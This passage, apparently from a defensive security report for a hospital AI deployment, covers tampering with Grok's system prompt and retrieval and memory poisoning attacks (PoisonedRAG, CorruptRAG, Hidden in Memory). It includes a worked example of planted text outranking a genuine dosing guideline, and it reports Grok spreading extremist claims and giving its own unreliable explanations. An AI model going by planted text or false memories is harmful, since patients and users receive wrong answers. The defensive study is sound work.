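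They replaced the key that signs container images on 23 October and moved to keyless signing on 15 November. The signing instructions in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) now include checking that the signature comes from the official release pipeline. This check would detect an image built elsewhere, but not the October images, because the official pipeline built them.

On 2 November the maintainers announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which normally receives fixes for an extended period but few new features. They had relaxed the device requirement to publish more often, and a slower schedule could give them less reason to relax it again. It would also give hospitals fewer updates to examine.

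A private registry, open since 12 November, provides fixes for the most severe flaws before the maintainers make them public. Its users can upgrade before attackers see the fix, which removes much of the conflict between waiting and patching. Users without access get the fix later, and the fix stays secret only if nobody leaks it. The registry also needs release controls at least as strict as the public ones, because its users have good reason to install its releases quickly.

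The security company Trail of Bits has since reviewed LiteLLM's code in a programme it runs with OpenAI. On 23 November the maintainers announced that they would release fixes for the flaws found in the review over the next three to four weeks, with fixes for the most severe flaws going to the private registry first. Gateway operators can therefore expect several security updates by about 21 December, and will have to decide whether to install each one at once or wait.

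## Changes after deployment, from Grok's altered instructions to poisoned document stores

The malicious LiteLLM releases changed software before it reached the server. An attacker or an employee can also subvert a running system, without touching the model's weights, by changing the text the model receives with each request. This text includes the system prompt, which contains the model's standing instructions, and any documents or stored memories the software adds. Editing the system prompt takes little skill and no training run, and it affects every conversation at once.

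### The unauthorised change to Grok in May 2025

Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now part of SpaceX), answers users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. In one example from AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025), a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, and Grok briefly discussed HBO before turning to South Africa.

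xAI gave its account late the next day, in a statement that VentureBeat reproduces. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. The change directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had got around xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

Users noticed the problem from Grok's replies, and it was over within a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that someone deleted many of the replies, which makes it hard for outsiders to count them.

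xAI promised three measures:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change
- to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems miss

The company did not publish the altered text, name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. The popular "rogue employee" story comes partly from one of Grok's own replies, which is almost no evidence because a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation without knowing what happened inside the company. An employee is still the most likely culprit, because xAI's second promise is about employees and an outsider would have needed stolen access. VentureBeat notes that Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but no public evidence shows who made the change or why.

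A similar case three months earlier suggests xAI required review but did not enforce it in software. In February, an employee added an instruction to Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Users found the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed the instruction.

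### Whether the promised measures held

Grok's next serious failure came within two months, on 8 July 2025, when it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to separate code that the bot relied on had restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which it did in threads with extremist posts.

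Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history on GitHub, so no one reading the published prompts would have seen it. xAI updated that history by hand, and Willison recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

xAI did keep publishing. Within days it put further corrections on GitHub, as Willison (2025) reports. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in November that the company was still releasing its prompts regularly. Anthropic published the prompts for its own apps, but the institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers. xAI therefore largely kept its first promise and was more open than most of its competitors, but in July the published text was not the whole of what the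 model received.

The monitoring team handled the July incident less well. Staff noticed bad replies in the morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI says it ran experiments to find which lines were responsible. With a known good version ready, staff could have restored it first and run the experiments afterwards.

It is harder to say whether xAI kept its promise about review. No later case of an employee bypassing review has become public, and xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. If someone reviewed that update, they missed its effect on the prompt. xAI's current framework, in effect since 30 June (xAI, 2026), names insiders among the threats and limits staff access by role. It also lists system prompts among the safeguards against dangerous requests, so an unreviewed edit to one could remove a safety measure as well as add a political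 opinion.

xAI (2025) described public scrutiny of Grok as a way to identify risks faster, and public comments on X are still one of the company's warning signals. Relying on public scrutiny is reasonable for a bot that replies in public, but a hospital can't do the same because usually only one physician sees each answer.

IBTimes UK reported in *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) that in August 2026 users made Grok post offensive messages by exploiting the short biographies on their X profiles. That explanation came from Grok, so it deserves no more trust than the "rogue employee" reply. If the profile text was the cause, monitoring is the only measure from May 2025 that would have helped, because nobody had to edit the standing instructions.

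### How a planted text reaches the model

Document retrieval gives outsiders a similar opening. An assistant like Saint-Luc's can't put a whole library into each prompt, so it has to select a few passages. A typical system does this in four steps:

1. **Split.** The software cuts each document into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. **Embed.** A separate model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
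3. **Rank.** The software embeds the user's question in the same way, scores the stored passages against it and keeps the highest few.
4. **Insert.** It copies those passages into the prompt, alongside the standing instructions and the question.

A common score is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, *q* for the question and *p* for the passage:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

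Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a question about a drug's dose has the embedding (0.6, 0.8).

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen menu | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Genuine dosing guideline | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 |
| Planted text that echoes the question and gives a false dose | (0.64, 0.77) | 0.999 |

The planted text ranks first because the score measures how closely a passage matches the question in subject and wording, not whether it is true. Adding a million unrelated documents to the store would not lower its rank, since only the few passages that answer the same question could outrank it. A few planted texts can therefore be enough even in a very large store.

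### From PoisonedRAG to CorruptRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) was the first research to demonstrate this kind of attack. The attacker picks a question and a false answer. The researchers treated writing the planted texts as an optimisation problem, searching for the texts most likely to make the model give that answer. With five planted texts per question in a store of millions, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. The researchers tested several defences and found them insufficient.

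According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack works only if the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer among the passages retrieved. Three planted texts are enough if the software retrieves five passages, but five are too few if it retrieves 20 and eight of those contain the correct answer. The paper proposes a more practical attack, CorruptRAG, one form of which can also spread the false answer to related questions. A hospital with plenty of good documents on a subject therefore has some protection against the 2024 attack, but it shouldn't count on that protection against later ones.

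*RevPRAG* (2024) describes a defence that checks the model's internal activity for signs of poisoned retrieval while it answers. Saint-Luc could try this because it runs its own model, but an organisation that rents a model over the internet usually can't see that activity. The researchers developed the method on known attacks, and a new kind of attack might produce different activity.

### False memories that outlast the document

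Many assistants keep notes between conversations so that users don't have to repeat themselves. A document planted by an attacker can cause the assistant to save a false note, which remains after the document is removed. At a hospital, a false note that a physician prefers summaries that leave out allergies could affect every patient that physician asks about.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hidden in Memory* with documents, web pages and code repositories that led assistants to store invented facts about their users. They checked whether the assistant saved the false memory, whether it later retrieved it, and whether the memory then influenced the conversation. Assistants saved the false memories up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6, but these figures cover only the first step. In a hypothetical case where an assistant later retrieved half of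 its false memories and half of those changed an answer, the whole attack would succeed about 25% of the time.

The newest benchmark, *MemoryDojo* (2026), describes the process with two equations:

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

*c*ₜ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

*M*ₜ is the memory after session *t*, *τ*ₜ is the full record of that session, and *U* is whatever the software does to update the memory. In the second equation, *ρ* selects the memories *c*ₜ that are relevant to the user's new request *x*ₜ. Each memory is built from the one before, so a single poisoned web page in session 3 can still affect session 30. In the benchmark, the attacker does not tamper with the system prompt, the user's requests or later results from the agent's tools.

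Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identified four channels through which an attacker can write to an agent's memory and found that existing prompt-injection defences fail to cover such attacks. This is probably because these defences look for commands, whereas a false memory can be an ordinary statement that does no harm until weeks later. Dash and colleagues also found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

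Simple measures stop some attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) discusses an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, that needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would defeat it. The paper also argues that researchers need to measure how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. An assistant that never saves anything from outside documents is safe from this attack, but it will forget things its user wanted it to keep. A reasonable compromise is to save facts from the user's own messages automatically and ask the user before saving anything from a document.

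### Controlling what enters the prompt

A hospital can manage its standing instructions like source code. A repository keeps every version, and only the release pipeline can write to the live system, after a second person has approved the change. Employees can't skip the review because their accounts can't edit the live instructions directly. This would have stopped the May 2025 change, provided that nobody could switch the rule off, as the attacker did at LiteLLM.

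Next, the hospital needs to check that the running instructions match the approved ones. A separate program can hash the fixed parts of the prompt just before it reaches the inference server and compare the result with the approved hash. The hash should leave out the date, the physician's name and the patient's details, which change with each request. The program must also flag any text outside the expected fields. Checking only the stored prompt file would probably have missed the July fault, because the old instructions came in through other code. The check is likely to add little overhead, as was true of the similar one that Arif and colleagues tested.

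This comparison doesn't work for retrieved documents, because they are supposed to vary. The hospital can instead control who may add documents to the store, and it can label each passage with its source. The software that receives a document should set the label from the sender's login, because a forged letter can carry any hospital's name.

Labels also let the software limit how many passages it retrieves from one source. Suppose the limit is two, and five of the retrieved passages contain the correct answer. An attacker who needs to outnumber them must get six planted passages retrieved, which requires control of at least three sources. The limit would do less against an attack like CorruptRAG, but it makes a single compromised practice much less useful to an attacker.

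### Tests, logs and the way back

Asking the system a fixed set of test questions every hour or after every change can reveal a problem whatever its cause. The questions should go through the same gateway and retrieval software as real requests. Because the wording of the answers will vary, a hospital can use a program to compare the facts in them, such as a dose.

The chance of success depends on how widely the change affects answers. If an altered instruction affects one reply in ten, a set of 50 varied questions will reveal it at least once with probability

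1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

If a change affects one reply in 1,000, the probability of detecting it is only about 5%. The May 2025 change to Grok was easy to detect because it appeared even in answers about baseball salaries and television channels. A planted document about one drug is hard to detect, so the hospital should include questions about the drugs for which a wrong dose would do the most harm. It should also keep some questions secret from the people who edit the instructions, who could otherwise tell the system to answer those questions normally.

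A log records who changed what and when. Each entry includes a hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes and reveals the tampering. An administrator could still rewrite the whole chain, so the software should immediately copy each entry to a machine that a different team runs. Investigators can then use the log to find which version to restore, though it doesn't prevent bad changes.

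Instructions are easy to restore because they are short. A document store needs regular snapshots, and staff who delete a poisoned document must also delete its passages and embeddings, or the software may keep retrieving them. Memory is the hardest to repair. If a poisoned page corrupted the memory in session 3 and staff discover it after session 30, restoring the memory from session 2 discards 28 sessions of notes. Staff can rebuild these notes by rerunning the updates without the poisoned page, but only if they kept the session records. Even then, the records of later sessions may contain answers that the false memory influenced.

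### Which defences catch an insider

An employee who skips the review and an approver who misuses their authority are both insiders, but they call for different defences.

| Defence | Employee who skips review | Approver who misuses their authority | Outsider who plants a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced review by a second person | Blocks the change | Blocks it if the other reviewer is honest and attentive | No effect |
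| Comparison with the approved instructions | Detects the change | Misses it, because the change has approval | No effect |
| Write permissions and source labels | Limit which stores the employee can alter | Little effect on stores the approver controls | Block or limit the attack |
| Tamper-evident log | Identifies the account | Identifies the account | Shows when the document arrived and from where |
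| Fixed test questions | Detect widespread changes | Detect widespread changes | Detect it if a question covers the subject |
| Return to a good version | Repairs the damage after detection | Repairs the damage after detection | Repairs the damage after detection |

Based on the public evidence, the February and May changes to Grok both belong in the first column. Enforced review is the best defense against such changes because it takes place before any user sees a reply.

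An approver is harder to stop because their changes pass every permission check. The second reviewer has to be able to refuse a change, which is difficult if the person proposing it is their manager or owns the company. Test questions help because they check the system's answers, regardless of who approved the change. They work only if the approver can't edit them or silence the alarm, so a different team should run them.
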